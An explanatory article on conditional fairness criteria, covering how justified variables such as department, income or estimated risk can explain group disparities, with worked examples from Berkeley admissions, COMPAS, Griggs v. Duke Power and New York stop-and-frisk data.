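# Conditional fairness: when justified variables make group differences acceptable, and how measurement error and injustice complicate the answer

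## What it means for a variable to explain a group difference

Conditional fairness is a family of criteria for judging decisions that favour one group more often than another. Under these criteria, the difference is acceptable if it disappears when we compare people who are alike in some respect that is a good reason for deciding differently, such as qualification, need or risk. For example, a hospital that operates on more old patients than young ones meets such a criterion if equally ill patients get the operation equally often, whatever their age. Any difference that remains after such a comparison is the unexplained gap.

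Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. The subject grew quickly once lenders, employers and courts began to rely on statistical predictions and computer scientists tried to define a fair prediction. Most of the formulas below come from that work, but they apply just as well to decisions made by a human committee.

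G is the protected group, a socially salient group such as a sex or a race. D is the decision, with D = 1 for the favourable one. J is the justified variable, a trait that someone thinks makes a difference in outcomes acceptable. Other authors call it explanatory or legitimate. Y is the outcome that the decision tries to predict, such as whether a borrower repays.

### Equal rates, and equal rates among like people

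The simplest criterion leaves J out. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when the favourable decision is equally frequent in every group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b) for all groups a and b.

Here P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that receives the favourable decision. Conditional statistical parity makes the same demand separately at each value of J:

P(D = 1 | G = a, J = j) = P(D = 1 | G = b, J = j) for all groups a and b and every value j that occurs in both.

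Statisticians write the first condition as D ⊥ G ("D is independent of G") and the second as D ⊥ G | J ("D is independent of G, given J"). When D is an amount or a score rather than a yes-or-no decision, independence requires the whole distribution of decisions to match, not just the average.

*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) motivates the conditional version with an employee of a consulting firm who complains that the firm treats her worse than the men in her position. By comparing herself with those men, she accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff, so position is her J. Any complaint about discrimination involves a choice of comparison like this, even if it is unstated.

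Neither criterion implies the other. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary lender that approves half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, so statistical parity holds. But 60% of the women have high incomes, and 60% of the men have low ones. The lender approves 80% of men and 60% of women with high incomes, 60% of men and 40% of women with medium incomes, and 40% of men and 20% of women with low incomes. The overall approval rates are equal only because the women tend to have higher incomes. If people with the same income are equally good risks, this lender discriminates against women at every income level.

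Several fairness criteria are conditional parity with a particular choice of J. The best known is separation, or equalized odds, in which J is the true outcome Y. It requires decisions to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome, or D ⊥ G | Y. Ritov and colleagues illustrate this with cannabis charges in Washington State, where, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, a Black adult was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour charge. If the two groups used cannabis at different rates, and the police charged every user and nobody else, statistical parity would fail but separation would hold. The ratio of 2.8 is therefore not enough to establish whether the police targeted anyone, because that also requires knowing who uses cannabis, which charge records do not contain.

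The same difficulty follows separation elsewhere. A university knows which programme a candidate chose before it decides, but a lender learns whether someone repays only afterwards, and only for the people to whom it lent. (Sufficiency, another common criterion, turns the condition around: it requires Y ⊥ G | D, equal outcomes among people who received the same decision.)

### Dividing a gap into two parts

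*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) criticized methods that forced a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to give men and women equal rates overall. Its motivating example used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records, in which women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A program that predicted the same average income for both sexes would assign men less than women for the same hours. The objection is sound, but the difference in hours would explain only a modest part of the income gap in these data. Women's average income was $10,900 and men's was $30,400. If pay rose in proportion to hours, women's shorter week would account for a little over $4,000 of that $19,500 difference.

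To separate what a variable explains from what it doesn't, they imagined a university with two programmes. A thousand women and a thousand men apply. Most of the women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into, and most of the men apply to computer science.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
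| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Admission rate without bias | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Admission rate with bias | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |

Without bias, the university admits 36% of men and 24% of women, but each programme admits men and women at the same rate. If programme is an acceptable J, it explains the whole 12-point gap. With bias, the gap grows to 22 points, and programme no longer explains all of it because each programme admits women at a lower rate than men.

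How much does it explain? Žliobaitė and colleagues define the explained part as the gap that would remain if each programme admitted men and women at one common rate. Write r(j) for that reference rate in programme j. Then

explained gap = Σ [P(J = j | men) − P(J = j | women)] × r(j),

where the sum runs over the programmes. Computer science draws 80% of the men and 20% of the women, and medicine the reverse, so the sum comes down to 0.6 × [r(computer science) − r(medicine)]. Only the distance between the two reference rates matters. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the plain average of the men's and women's rates in each programme, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained part is then 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, and the other 10 are what they call bad discrimination.

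The common rate is a hypothetical rate for a university that did not discriminate, and there is more than one way to define it. An obvious alternative is each programme's actual admission rate for men and women pooled, which was 17% in medicine (170 of 1,000 applicants) and 43% in computer science (430 of 1,000). (The paper misprints the second figure as 44% in one place.) With these rates, the difference between the programmes is 26 points, the explained part rises to 15.6 points, and only 6.4 points count as discrimination.

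The men's rates alone, or the women's alone, would also give 12 and 10, which might suggest that the pooled figure is the odd one out. This agreement is an accident of the example, in which the bias is 10 points in both programmes. Suppose that medicine admits 20% of everybody, while computer science admits 50% of men and 30% of women. The overall gap is again 22 points, but the reference rates part company:

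| Reference rate | Explained, bias in both programmes | Explained, bias in computer science only |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rates | 12 | 18 |
| Women's rates | 12 | 6 |
| Average of the two | 12 | 12 |
| Pooled rates | 15.6 | 15.6 |

With the same data and the same J, then, the unexplained part of a 22-point gap can be anything from 4 points to 16.

Žliobaitė and colleagues defend the average with a model of how discrimination happens. The decision-maker scores each candidate on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and admits everyone above a threshold. Only candidates near the threshold are affected. If men and women in a programme are equally capable, the share of men who gain a place through the bonus is about the same as the share of women who lose one, so the fair rate lies halfway between the men's and women's admission rates. On this model, pooling men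 and women gives the wrong rate for medicine. Most applicants to medicine are women, so the penalty on women lowers the pooled rate and makes the programme look more selective than it is. A computer program trained on such rates would discriminate by subject instead of by sex.

That argument is good where the threshold is fixed, as when a bank grants credit to anyone who qualifies, but weaker where the number of places is fixed. With 170 places in medicine and 430 in computer science, even-handed committees would admit 17% of each sex in medicine and 43% in computer science. Overall, they would admit 22.2% of women and 37.8% of men, leaving a gap of 15.6 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues list university admission among the cases in which a fixed number of places may be the more reasonable assumption, which fits poorly with how they use their own example.

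The calculation also assumes that the law or an expert has specified G and J beforehand, that past discrimination acted directly on sex rather than through a proxy, and that the men and women applying to each programme are equally capable. The last assumption is important because if the women who applied for computer science were stronger than the men, equal admission rates would themselves be a sign of bias.

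A simulation in the same paper shows a loophole in conditional parity, which requires equal rates within each programme but doesn't limit differences between programmes. Žliobaitė and colleagues generated 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants with random test scores, and built in a bias against women but no difference in standards between the programmes. They then removed sex from the data and trained a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, on the results. Where most of the women applied for medicine, the tree learned to mark down applicants to medicine. It treated men and women with equal scores alike within each programme, so it satisfied conditional parity, but it still passed on the old discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore also require each programme's rate to stay at the reference rate. This means the choice of reference rate affects future applicants as well as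 how past admissions are judged.

### Berkeley, 1973

The invented university is based on the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, its graduate division considered 8,442 men and 4,321 women, and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a difference far too large to put down to chance. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the records in the journal *Science* in 1975. Because each department made its own decisions, the researchers looked at departments one by one. The disadvantage to women then disappeared, because women had applied in larger numbers to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After the adjustment, the researchers found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women", as quoted by Ritov and colleagues.

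The six largest departments show the pattern. The rates here are those that Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, use for their calculation:

| Department | All applicants | Women among them | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
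| E | 584 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

The six departments together admitted about 44% of men and 30% of women. Yet women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the departments and trailed by only 3 and 4 points in the other two. This kind of reversal when groups are merged is called Simpson's paradox. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had each applied to the departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

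That 4-point advantage for women depends on the weights, much as the split of the invented gap depended on the reference rate. Nearly all of it comes from department A, to which only 108 women applied. Weighting the departments by where women applied nearly eliminates the difference between the sexes, while weighting them by where men applied increases it to about 7 points. Women are not at a disadvantage under any of these weightings. It is safer to conclude that department accounts for the whole of the original gap in these six departments, and that the size of women's remaining advantage is uncertain.

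Žliobaitė and colleagues cite the case as one in which there was no discrimination. Bickel and his co-authors concluded, more narrowly, that the admissions committees were on the whole fair and that the bias came earlier. Women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that were more crowded, less well funded and less likely to lead to a degree or a good job. Their study made department the standard example of an explanatory variable, but it also contains the usual doubt about treating it as one.

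The data also include no measure of how well qualified the applicants were. If the few women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, even a 20-point advantage might be too small. Statisticians call the error from leaving out a relevant variable omitted-variable bias. The records also don't cover women who never applied, perhaps because they had heard how a department treated its female students. Mitchell and colleagues point out that prediction systems in general have this problem, because a fairness test that covers only the people being decided on can miss unfairness in how they came to be in that group.

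### What happens as variables are added

If department is not enough, we can add grades, test scores and experience to J, but the groups eventually become too small for reliable comparisons. Berkeley's 12,763 applicants were spread over 101 departments and inter-departmental majors, with an average of about 43 women in each. Dividing the applicants further into five bands of grades would lower that average to between eight and nine, and adding two bands of work experience would lower it to about four. An admission rate computed from four people is very unreliable, and many cells would contain no women or no men, so their rates could not be compared.

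Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that with enough variables, every applicant is unique, so an auditor can't observe any discrimination because nobody is similar enough to anyone else to compare. They suggest forming larger groups of roughly similar people instead. They tried this on the census data with a clustering algorithm, using between 5 and 16 clusters, after removing income and the variables most closely tied to sex. With these clusters as J, methods that aimed at equal overall rates overcorrected and left men at a disadvantage, while methods that worked inside each cluster brought the unexplained gap close to zero. Each grouping defines a different J, so the choice of grouping matters, but they left the question of how to form groups well for later work.

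Adding variables to J leaves fewer people in each cell, which a bigger sample would help with, but it also changes what the criterion means, regardless of sample size. Suppose J contains every feature that the decision-maker sees apart from G. Then D ⊥ G | J requires only that two people with the same values of J have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group. Any rule that ignores group membership passes. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, treat conditional parity given all permissible traits as equivalent to a ban on using the sensitive ones.

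Such a ban is easy to get around. Ritov and colleagues give the example of American car insurers, which have long charged drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods more, citing a higher risk of accidents. In a segregated city, postcode is a good predictor of a driver's race. An insurer that uses postcode but not race satisfies conditional parity if J includes postcode. Ritov and colleagues consider the criterion vacuous in that case, because including an attribute in J permits discrimination on it. If postcode is removed from J, leaving, say, driving record, the same insurer with the same prices may violate conditional parity.

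The criterion's demands therefore depend on which variables are in J. If J is empty, the criterion is statistical parity, which allows no difference between groups. It becomes blindness to group membership when J contains every other feature, and then any difference those features produce is allowed. People who agree that "like cases should be treated alike" can thus favor opposite extremes.

### Measuring and enforcing the criterion when J has many values

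Most cases of practical interest lie between the two ends, where J is a variable such as income or an exam score and takes dozens of values. One could train a separate model for each value, but each would have little data. Letting the model use only J would guarantee conditional parity but make the model much less accurate. Ghassemi and colleagues, mostly at JPMorgan, look for something in between, and they begin by asking how to express a partial violation as a single number.

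At each value j, they use the Wasserstein distance to compare the model's outputs for the two groups. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For yes-or-no decisions, it equals the difference between the two groups' rates, so for the imaginary lender above the distance is 0.2 at each income level. For loan amounts, the distance is positive even when the two groups have the same average but different spreads.

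Combining the distances across levels again requires weights. Ghassemi and colleagues offer three options: count every level equally, weight each level by its share of the population, or weight it by the average of its shares in the two groups so that the larger group does not dominate. For Berkeley's six departments, equal weights would give an average distance of 5.8 points, and weighting by applicants would give 6.4. Both exceed the 4 points that Freedman and colleagues' rates imply, because distances have no sign, so the gaps in departments that favoured men and those that favoured women add up instead of partly cancelling.

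Another measure treats the problem as one of moving probability, with an infinite penalty for moving it between different values of J. Taken literally, this makes the distance infinite whenever the groups differ in J at all, which is the situation conditional criteria are for. The version used in the computations has a large finite penalty instead.

To enforce the criterion, they add the measure to the quantity that the model minimises during training:

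average prediction error + λ × conditional disparity.

The number λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a smaller disparity. The method based on weighted distances is called FairLeap, and the one based on a finite penalty is called FairBiT. Both learn from all the data at once and don't need a person's group as an input when making predictions.

Ghassemi and colleagues tested FairBiT and FairLeap with a small neural network on four public datasets, which cover income, drug use, law students and crime in American communities. They compared them with other methods, including an earlier one built for the same purpose, by plotting each method's predictive power against its disparity. FairBiT was among the best compromises on all four datasets when they scored disparity by the measure it approximates, and so was the equal-weights version of FairLeap when they used its own measure.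 Both also did well on the other's measure, which is more telling because each was built to reduce its own. The earlier method was among the best compromises only on the law-student data, and only by one of the two measures. A technique that adjusts the data beforehand kept its accuracy but failed to enforce conditional fairness, and the model restricted to J had no disparity but predicted poorly.

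Cells with few people are still a problem, because the method assumes that every value of J occurs in both groups and that someone has divided a continuous variable such as income into bands with several people in each. However, it doesn't need to learn a separate model from each band.

### Construct, record and decision

The formulas so far have treated J as known. That is reasonable for a programme of study, which an application form records without error, but not for most of the traits that people want to put into J. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separate three things that discussions of fairness often confuse: the construct, which is the true value of the trait on which the decision-maker would like to base the decision; the record, which is what somebody measured; and the decision, which can draw only on the record.

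The paper's example is a college that wants students with grit, roughly passion and perseverance towards a goal. No one can observe grit directly, so researchers ask applicants to describe themselves in a survey, and the college gets the score. The paper also pairs intelligence with an IQ score, success at school with a grade average, and knowledge of a job with years spent in a similar one. Some pairs are less plausible, such as a person's propensity to commit crime with a family history of it, and aversion to risk with age. A record may be the construct plus noise, a mixture of several constructs, or unrelated to any of them.

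Let W be the recorded measure of J. People who defend a group difference by pointing to qualifications are claiming that D ⊥ G | J, but an auditor can check only whether D ⊥ G | W. A college passes this check if it treats men and women with equal survey scores alike, no matter what the survey measures. Inferring D ⊥ G | J from D ⊥ G | W requires an assumption about how W relates to J, or about whether the groups differ in J at all. Friedler and colleagues call such an assumption a worldview.

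Mitchell and colleagues distinguish inaccurate records from accurate records of an unjust world. Credit files can be inaccurate because they count loans repaid to banks. Immigrant communities have at times relied more on informal lending, so a file can understate how reliably someone has repaid. The outcome Y can be inaccurate too. Studies of reoffending usually count arrests, so a group that the police arrest more readily will appear to commit more crime than it does. Perfect measurement of crime would remove this error, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions and decisions about what to count as a crime. What Bickel and his co-authors said about women's schooling also concerns accurate records of injustice, since nobody thought that Berkeley had recorded the wrong departments.

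Some records are incomplete on purpose. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, although it might still help predict default. The limit depends on how long a past failure should count against a person, and we can't decide that by making the record more accurate.

The formula D ⊥ G | J also doesn't specify which traits belong in J. Ghassemi and colleagues leave the choice to the user. Žliobaitė and colleagues require that J be related to group membership and informative about the decision, and leave the rest to the law or to experts, though some philosophers dispute this division of labour. The two statistical conditions are not enough to choose J, because a close proxy for G can meet both very well. In the census data, the same calculation showed that working hours explained some of the income gap between men and women, and that a variable called "relationship",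 whose values include "husband" and "wife", explained a large part of it. Žliobaitė and colleagues consider hours a perfectly valid reason for a difference in income, but suspect that "relationship" is little more than a proxy for sex.

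## The case for accepting differences that qualifications explain

Many people would define J as the trait the decision is about, such as ability for a job, medical need for an operation, or risk of default for a loan. On this view, the group totals don't matter as long as people equal in that trait have the same chance.

Suppose an employer has 100 jobs and 200 applicants. In group a, 60 of the 100 applicants can do the work, and in group b, 40 of the 100 can. An employer who recognises ability will fill every job with a capable person, 60 from group a and 40 from group b. Statistical parity would require 50 from each, so ten capable people in group a would lose their places to ten people in group b who can't do the work. Friedler and colleagues describe this kind of result as discrimination against the group that performs better, since its members receive worse decisions than less skilled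 members of the other group. The argument only works if the figures of 60 and 40 are right.

### Alike in risk or alike in outcome

The complaint of those ten people rests on the old principle that like cases deserve like treatment. People can accept this principle and still disagree about which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates this with COMPAS, a program that many American states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to have a high score. But Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended equally often. ProPublica counted defendants as alike if they had the same outcome, while the program's defenders counted them as alike if they had the same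 score. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both standards.

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, defend the comparison by risk with an imaginary judge who can tell high-risk defendants from low-risk ones without error and detains only the high-risk ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of low-risk defendants and 40% of high-risk defendants would break the terms of their release. If 70 of 100 white defendants are low-risk, the judge releases 63 of the 81 who would have complied, or 78%. If only 30 of 100 Black defendants are low-risk, the judge releases 27 of the 69 who would have complied, or 39%. Separation fails badly, although the judge held everyone to the same standard and could not have known which high-risk defendants would have complied.

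Error rates depend on the mix of risks in each group as well as on the decision-maker's rule, which statisticians call the problem of inframarginality. The example is a convincing defence of the judge but a less convincing defence of the result, because 42 Black defendants and 18 white ones are still in jail although they would have done nothing wrong. Someone could object to that without blaming the judge.

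### Who gains from accuracy

Decisions that follow risk closely can also be better for the people they affect. Grossman and colleagues examined about 1.5 million police stops across California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people who were, on the recorded information, equally likely to be carrying contraband. The researchers compared the officers' choices with a simple rule of searching everyone whose estimated risk was above a threshold. Some versions of the rule would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps, so fewer people would have been searched for nothing.

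Sometimes accuracy requires information about the group itself. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A risk model that leaves out sex therefore overestimates women's risk. This makes the view different from simply ignoring group membership. If risk justifies a difference, and sex helps to predict risk, then ignoring sex can lead to unequal treatment of equally risky people.

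The appeal to accuracy has limits. If an accurate lender turns down an applicant who would have repaid, that applicant gains nothing from the lender's good record with everyone else. The California result also comes from particular police agencies whose searches were poorly targeted. Where decision-makers already follow risk closely, they may have no way to improve accuracy that also narrows the gap.

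### What you see is what you get

All of this assumes that the decision-maker can tell who is qualified. Friedler and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They call a procedure fair if people who are close together in the construct receive decisions that are close together:

if |J(x) − J(y)| ≤ ε, then |D(x) − D(y)| ≤ ε′, for any two people x and y,

where ε and ε′ are small tolerances. (The general definition allows any measure of distance, so J can combine several traits.) The condition places no demand on people who are far apart. It permits different treatment of the strong and the weak candidate without requiring it.

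A college sees only applicants' records, so it can meet this condition only if differences between records match differences between people, up to a small error. Friedler and colleagues call this worldview "what you see is what you get". If two applicants' scores differ by 5 points and the error in that difference is at most 1 point, their true abilities differ by between 4 and 6 points. A college that treats applicants with similar scores alike will therefore treat applicants with similar abilities nearly alike, as one of the paper's theorems confirms.

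The worldview assumes less than its name suggests. It requires only that some combination of records, such as test scores and school grades, puts applicants in about the right places, so no single record has to be accurate. It also implies nothing about innate talent or how people acquired their abilities. A college that wants students who are well prepared when admitted can take an exam mark at face value, but it would have much more trouble defending that mark if it were looking for the potential applicants had at birth. People who reject the worldview also have to assume something they can't observe, because correcting the records requires knowing which way they err and by how much.

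We can't settle the question from the records, though, because an accurate test and a biased one could produce the same scores. Friedler and colleagues themselves cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. The assumption that "what you see is what you get" is therefore best defended separately for each type of record.

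### Scores that mean the same for everyone

Two philosophers have turned the idea into conditions on risk scores. Here J is a person's true risk and W is the score. Brian Hedden (2021), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, considers many statistical criteria and concludes that only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness:

P(Y = 1 | W = w, G = g) = w for every score w and every relevant group g.

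Among people with a score of 30%, 30% of each group should have the outcome. This is sufficiency plus the requirement that the score equal the actual frequency. If 30% of the men and 15% of the women with that score reoffended, a judge who interpreted the score the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. The same score would then be evidence of a different level of risk depending on the person's group, and Hedden regards that as treating people differently because of their group.

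Lily Hu (2025) objects that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, still won't mean the same thing for every group they belong to. Unless a predictor is perfect, it will be miscalibrated for some group. For instance, if 100 people have a score of 30% and 30 of them go on to reoffend, those 30 form a group whose true reoffending rate is 100%.

Hedden's definition offers a partial reply, since it covers only relevant groups, and nobody could pick out those 30 people in advance. But young Black women and elderly immigrants are recognisable groups. A defender of calibration has to explain which groups count, and statistics can't settle that. Hu's objection weakens the claim that calibration guarantees a common meaning more than it weakens Hedden's claim that a known failure of calibration between two races is unfair.

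Benjamin Eva (2022) proposes a condition called base-rate tracking. The base rate is how common the outcome is in a group, and differences between groups' average scores must mirror the differences between their base rates:

average W in group a − average W in group b = P(Y = 1 | G = a) − P(Y = 1 | G = b).

Eva's reason is that it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. Any score that is calibrated within both groups meets this condition, because averaging a calibrated score over a group gives the group's base rate. But a score can also meet the condition without being calibrated. If half of each group has a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, a program that swaps the two scores still gets the average of 30% right, even though it gives the riskier people the lower score.

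The *Encyclopedia* answers Eva with the example of airport security, following Frederick Schauer. Passengers are not equally likely to carry a forbidden item, yet every bag is scanned, and most people see that as the fair arrangement. Extra screening for riskier passengers would need defending. Eva's supporters could reply that the condition applies to scores, while scanning every bag is a decision, which the airport can make without believing that all passengers are equally risky. That reply is reasonable, but it limits the condition, because accurate scores then leave open whether anyone should act on the differences. The airport's policy satisfies conditional parity, because if D is the same for everyone, it is also the same at each level of J.

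Another weakness of calibration and base-rate tracking is that both can be satisfied even when equally risky people receive different scores. A program that gives every man a score of 30% and every woman a score of 10%, the correct averages for their sex, meets both conditions perfectly. But a man and a woman whose full records each indicate a 20% risk would receive scores 20 points apart. Treating equally risky people alike requires estimating each person's risk from everything known about them, then comparing how decision-makers treated people at the same level of risk.

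### Controlling for too much

Researchers usually test for discrimination with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how a decision varies with group membership while holding other variables fixed. If the model omits something relevant, such as a payment history that the lender saw but the researcher didn't, omitted-variable bias can produce a false disparity. A "kitchen sink" regression, as Jung and colleagues call it, includes every variable in the records to guard against this, but it can introduce what the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias.

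The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, and few of its Black employees had one. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement unlawful. A statistician who tested the company's promotions while controlling for diplomas would have found nothing wrong, because Black and white employees with the same education had the same chances.

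Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a small model of the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the work. Nobody without a diploma gets promoted. For people with one, the chance of promotion rises evenly from 0 to 100% with experience, which is distributed the same way in both races. If 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, then at equal experience the company promotes, on average, 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees, a gap of 20 points. Also controlling for diplomas reduces the gap to zero. Both numbers are correct. The zero means that the company didn't use race in addition to the diploma, while the 20 points measure the diploma rule's effect on Black employees.

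Leaving out the diploma would probably discard some information about how well someone will do, because in practice almost every variable carries a little. A postcode may be a proxy for race and also help predict risk. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their influence at a justifiable level, which the researcher would then have to find and defend.

Police stops in New York show how much the choice of controls can change a measured racial difference. The city's police department asked RAND, an American research institute, to examine its stops of pedestrians in 2006. Officers had frisked 45% of the Black and Hispanic suspects they stopped and 29% of the white ones. RAND's *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?* found that the differences were considerably smaller, though some remained, after matching people on more than 25 features of the stop, including the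 suspected crime, the time and the place. This matching treats each of these features as a good reason for a frisk. But RAND also found that, among the people officers frisked, white suspects were 70% more likely than Black suspects to have a weapon.

The second figure suggests that officers demanded less evidence before frisking Black people, but it doesn't prove it, because comparisons of success rates are also subject to inframarginality. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank whose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and whose Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance. Its Black borrowers will repay more often than its white ones, as if they had faced a higher standard, even though the bank applied the same standard to everyone.

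### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing people at equal levels of estimated risk. They analysed 2.2 million stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. American police may frisk someone they have stopped (pat down the outer clothing) if they believe the person has a weapon. A frisk therefore has a clear purpose, and its result is easy to record. Here D = 1 means a frisk, the unfavourable decision, and Y = 1 means that a frisk would find a weapon.

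The first step is to estimate each person's risk,

J = P(Y = 1 | X, G),

where X is everything else on record before the frisk: age, sex, time, place, suspected crime, and the officer's reasons for the stop, such as a "suspicious bulge". Only a frisk reveals whether someone is armed, so the researchers trained a model on the people whom officers frisked in 2008 and 2009. They then used it to give an estimated risk, W, to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, including people whom officers had not frisked. Race and its possible proxies all go into the model, but each can count only as far as it predicts weapons. This does the work of Ayres's cap without anyone having to choose one.

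In the second step, a regression predicts the frisk from group membership and estimated risk alone:

log-odds of D = 1 are θ(G) + g(W).

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The function g describes how frisks vary with risk, and θ(G) is what group membership adds to the log-odds at equal risk, with θ set to zero for white pedestrians. If θ is 0.7 for some group, its members have about twice the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians at equal risk.

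Before any adjustment, officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. The results of the different comparisons, as odds relative to white pedestrians, are roughly these:

| Held equal in the comparison | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Every recorded feature | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
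| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Most of the disparity disappears in the ordinary regression, even though Jung and colleagues had already removed hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race. The problem is that the regression still controls for features such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which hardly predict weapons. Controlling for furtive movements treats every frisk that officers based on them as justified.

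Adjusting for risk, by contrast, makes the disparity larger than in the raw data. The model estimates that 2.7% of the white people whom officers stopped had weapons, against 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. If risk were the only ground for a frisk, officers should have frisked white pedestrians at a higher rate than the other two groups. Equal frisk rates would have satisfied statistical parity but still been unfair to the minorities. Accepting differences that qualifications explain can therefore expose unfairness as well as explain gaps away.

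Jung and colleagues simulated ten million stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded features but never directly on race. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. From a sample of 100,000 stops, risk-adjusted regression recovered these figures almost exactly, while the ordinary regression found practically no disparity. A high risk-adjusted figure therefore doesn't prove that officers acted on race, since they may just have relied on poor indicators of danger that happened to be more common in one group.

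The single figure also averages over levels of risk, which can hide reversals. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people at every risk level. Among low-risk people, they frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk people that order was reversed. Which of these two groups had the higher average frisk rate therefore depends on how the risk levels are weighted, as it did for Berkeley's departments.

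Risk may not be the only legitimate reason for a frisk either. Some would argue that frequent frisks deter crime in dangerous neighbourhoods, and the last row of the table allows for this by comparing people in the same precinct and type of place. This adds location back as a control, but location may justify only part of the difference it explains, so the 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians could be an underestimate.

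### Allowing for what officers saw

Risk-adjusted regression addresses bias from included variables, but omitted variables can still distort its estimates of risk. For example, an officer may have frisked someone partly because of evasive answers that the officer didn't record. The people frisked would then be more dangerous than others with identical records, and a model trained on them would overstate the risk posed by people who weren't frisked.

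The third step tests how much this could matter. Jung and colleagues adapt a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. They assume there is one hidden yes-or-no trait and choose values for how common it is in each group, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon. Given these values, the observed frisks and weapons determine the rest of the model, so the researchers can recalculate everyone's risk and run the second step again. Because nobody knows the right values, they try a grid of them, with any prevalence from 0 to 100% and effects on the odds ranging from nothing to a tripling, and report the lowest and highest disparities that result.

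To check whether allowing for a tripling was enough, Jung and colleagues used the artificial stops, where they knew the true disparities, and deleted 20 entries about the circumstances of the stop, such as whether the person fitted a description. The allowance was more than enough to cover the true values. With the same allowance in the real data, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than equally risky white people, with or without the adjustment for location. The benchmark is sensible, but it assumes that the information officers left off the form mattered no more than what they recorded.

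In the later version, Jung and colleagues replace the three numbers with one, the average gap between people's true and estimated risks. They consider a gap of 0.7 percentage points, which corresponds to severe omissions in a simulation and is large compared with the overall weapon rate of 1.7%. They divided the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the stops. The estimates were similar in all three sets but less robust than the estimate for the whole city. In the set where at least 97% of stops involved non-white people, an error of 0.7 points might be enough to reverse the sign of the disparity.

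Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, address omitted variables in another way. New York assigns defendants to judges almost at random, which lets them estimate each race's average risk of misconduct without knowing everything the judges saw. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. But their measure compares defendants with the same eventual conduct, so Grossman and colleagues object that it would usually show disparate impact even for a judge who never misjudges a risk.

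### The outcome has to be right

Weapon possession suits this method about as well as any outcome could, because an officer who frisks someone either finds a weapon or doesn't. Officers also frisked more than 40% of even the least risky people they stopped, so the model had plenty of cases to learn from at every level of risk.

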